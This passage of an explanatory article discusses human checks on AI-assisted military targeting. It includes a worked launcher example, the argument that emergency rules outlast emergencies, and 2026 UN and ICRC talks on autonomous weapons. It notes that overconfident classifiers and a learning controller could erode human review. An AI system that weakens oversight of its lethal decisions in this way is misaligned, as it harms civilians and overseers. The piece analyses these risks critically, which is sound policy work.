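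This can happen when the battlefield changes. Lowrance and colleagues note that software trained on summer pictures of exposed vehicles will probably make mistakes on winter pictures of half-hidden ones. Its scores may still be high, since image classifiers are often overconfident about unfamiliar pictures. To guard against this, a staff can have analysts check a random sample of high-scoring targets every day, and can set the dial lower after the first snowfall until the results of those checks are in.

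The paper presents a design and leaves experiments for later. One of its ideas for future work is to replace the written rules with a program that learns how much checking to require from how often people corrected its past decisions. If tired officers approve everything, the program will record no corrections and start requiring fewer checks.

### One launcher in three places

Suppose software finds a mobile rocket launcher that will stay where it is for about ten minutes, and gives the detection a confidence score of 95. The launcher could be in empty farmland, at the edge of a town, or beside a unit that may hold nuclear missiles. With only two inputs and the dial in the same position, the controller would set the same level of checking in all three cases. Its designers say it could take more inputs, including the likely harm to civilians and friendly troops. For the launcher beside the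 possible nuclear unit, it would also need an input for the risk of escalation.

The table shows how a staff might choose instead. All the times are invented.

| | Empty farmland | Edge of a town | Beside a possible nuclear unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Analyst checks live video: 30 s | Analyst also uses a second sensor: 2 min | Specialist also identifies the vehicles nearby: 3 min |
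| Civilians | Recent picture: 20 s | Full damage estimate: 3 min | Recent picture: 20 s |
| Legal advice | Given earlier, on the standing order | Lawyer reads the estimate as it takes shape: no added time | Lawyer and policy adviser, during identification: no added time |
| Clearance | Mostly settled in advance: 10 s | 30 s | 10 s |
| Approval | Brigade fires officer: 20 s | Division commander: 90 s | Theatre commander, under a prior ruling: 90 s; otherwise national leaders: an hour or more |
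| Total | 80 s | 7 min | 5 min, or over an hour |

In the farmland, the staff drops outside vetting, the full damage estimate and the lawyer's review of each strike. It keeps the analyst, because a hay trailer can look like a launcher. It also keeps the recent picture, because nothing else would reveal a family camping in the field.

At the edge of the town, the checks take seven minutes, which leaves three for the weapon to arrive. A large rocket would arrive in time. A small missile would spare the nearest houses, but it needs six minutes. The staff can solve this by sending an armed drone towards the town as soon as the launcher appears, so that the drone is close when the general decides. If the launcher drives off first, the drone can follow it into open country, where the shorter list of checks applies. If the launcher is already firing at friendly troops, the general may have to decide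 within a minute based on whatever the staff knows, but he still has to weigh the harm to the townspeople.

In the third place, the main danger is escalation, which a damage estimate doesn't measure. The specialist's check is the one that matters, because she may be the only one who knows that the trucks 200 metres away carry nuclear missiles. The prior ruling in the table might let the theatre commander hit a launcher that is about to fire, provided he uses a weapon too small to damage the trucks. If national leaders keep the decision for themselves, they have to accept that the launcher will probably escape.

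### Why loosened rules outlast the emergency

The invented headquarters that received 60 targets an hour could put 20 an hour through every check. If the fighting dies down and only ten an hour arrive, it could restore all the checks that afternoon. The order that exempted targets in open country may stay in force anyway, because keeping it requires no decision. Restoring the checks requires a signed order, and whoever signs it will probably be blamed if a launcher escapes the next day and kills soldiers, while usually nobody hears of it if a restored check saves a family. By the time the fighting eases, the spare analysts may also have other jobs, and newcomers may think the short procedure is normal.

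The Israeli military loosened its limits in October 2023 and later tightened them only in part, which may be an example of emergency rules outlasting the emergency. Israeli commanders could answer that the emergency wasn't over, which is hard to disprove if an order doesn't say what would end it.

If the order loosening a rule has an expiry date, keeping the rule loose also requires a decision. The order might lapse after 72 hours unless a senior officer renews it. The staff can show the officer the number of strikes, the refusals and the latest review results before each renewal, so that it doesn't become a habit. Units need warning before the order lapses so that a battery doesn't lose its authority to fire halfway through an attack.

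The headquarters can set conditions for restoring approval levels sooner. It might bring back every check when fewer than 15 targets an hour have arrived for three hours, and relax the checks again only when the rate rises above 25. The gap between the two rates keeps the rules from switching back and forth, which matters because crews who lose track of the current rule can make fatal mistakes, as Patriot crews did in 2003. The headquarters might also restore checks when the link to an intelligence agency comes back, the fighting reaches a town, or a review finds too many errors.

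A review of past strikes needs a sample large enough to rule out a high error rate. If reviewers pick 50 of 3,000 strikes at random and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 6 per cent, or 180 bad strikes. If they find nothing wrong in 300, it could still be about 1 per cent, or 30 strikes. At ten minutes each, 300 reviews take 50 hours, which five people can do in a long day. Reviewers also need sources other than the military's own video, since Lewis and colleagues found that Pentagon assessments tend to underestimate civilian harm.

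All of this depends on records. Investigators need the kinds of record that could settle the cause at Minab, as well as the order, with its limits and expiry date, and any refusals. Software can log most of this automatically, so the speed of the fighting is a poor reason for not having these records.

### What governments and the Red Cross propose

The ICRC has the clearest list of minimum rules for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Its working paper proposes banning weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, for example by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The rules would limit autonomous attacks on objects to those that are military objectives by nature. A drone could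 still select and attack the launcher in the farmland by itself, even if the attack might kill the launcher's crew, but it could not target the crew.

Governments have agreed on less. On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group adopted by consensus a report on what an international instrument might contain. The group's chairman told a meeting the following week that the report covers human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. The July draft had already dropped the limit to military objectives by nature. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to human control set no new legal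 standard and do not require constant direct control.

Britain welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not call for a treaty. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy accepts limits set in advance as one form of this involvement, so it could allow a bounded order like the one for the drones.

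The report went to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start treaty negotiations failed.

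The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution passed the month before in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

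Even a strong treaty might leave out much of what happens in a targeting cell. The December 2025 draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. An officer who approves each of Maven's proposals after 36 seconds has stepped in, so his work would fall outside that definition. How much time he gets and what information he sees would still depend on existing law and his government's rules.
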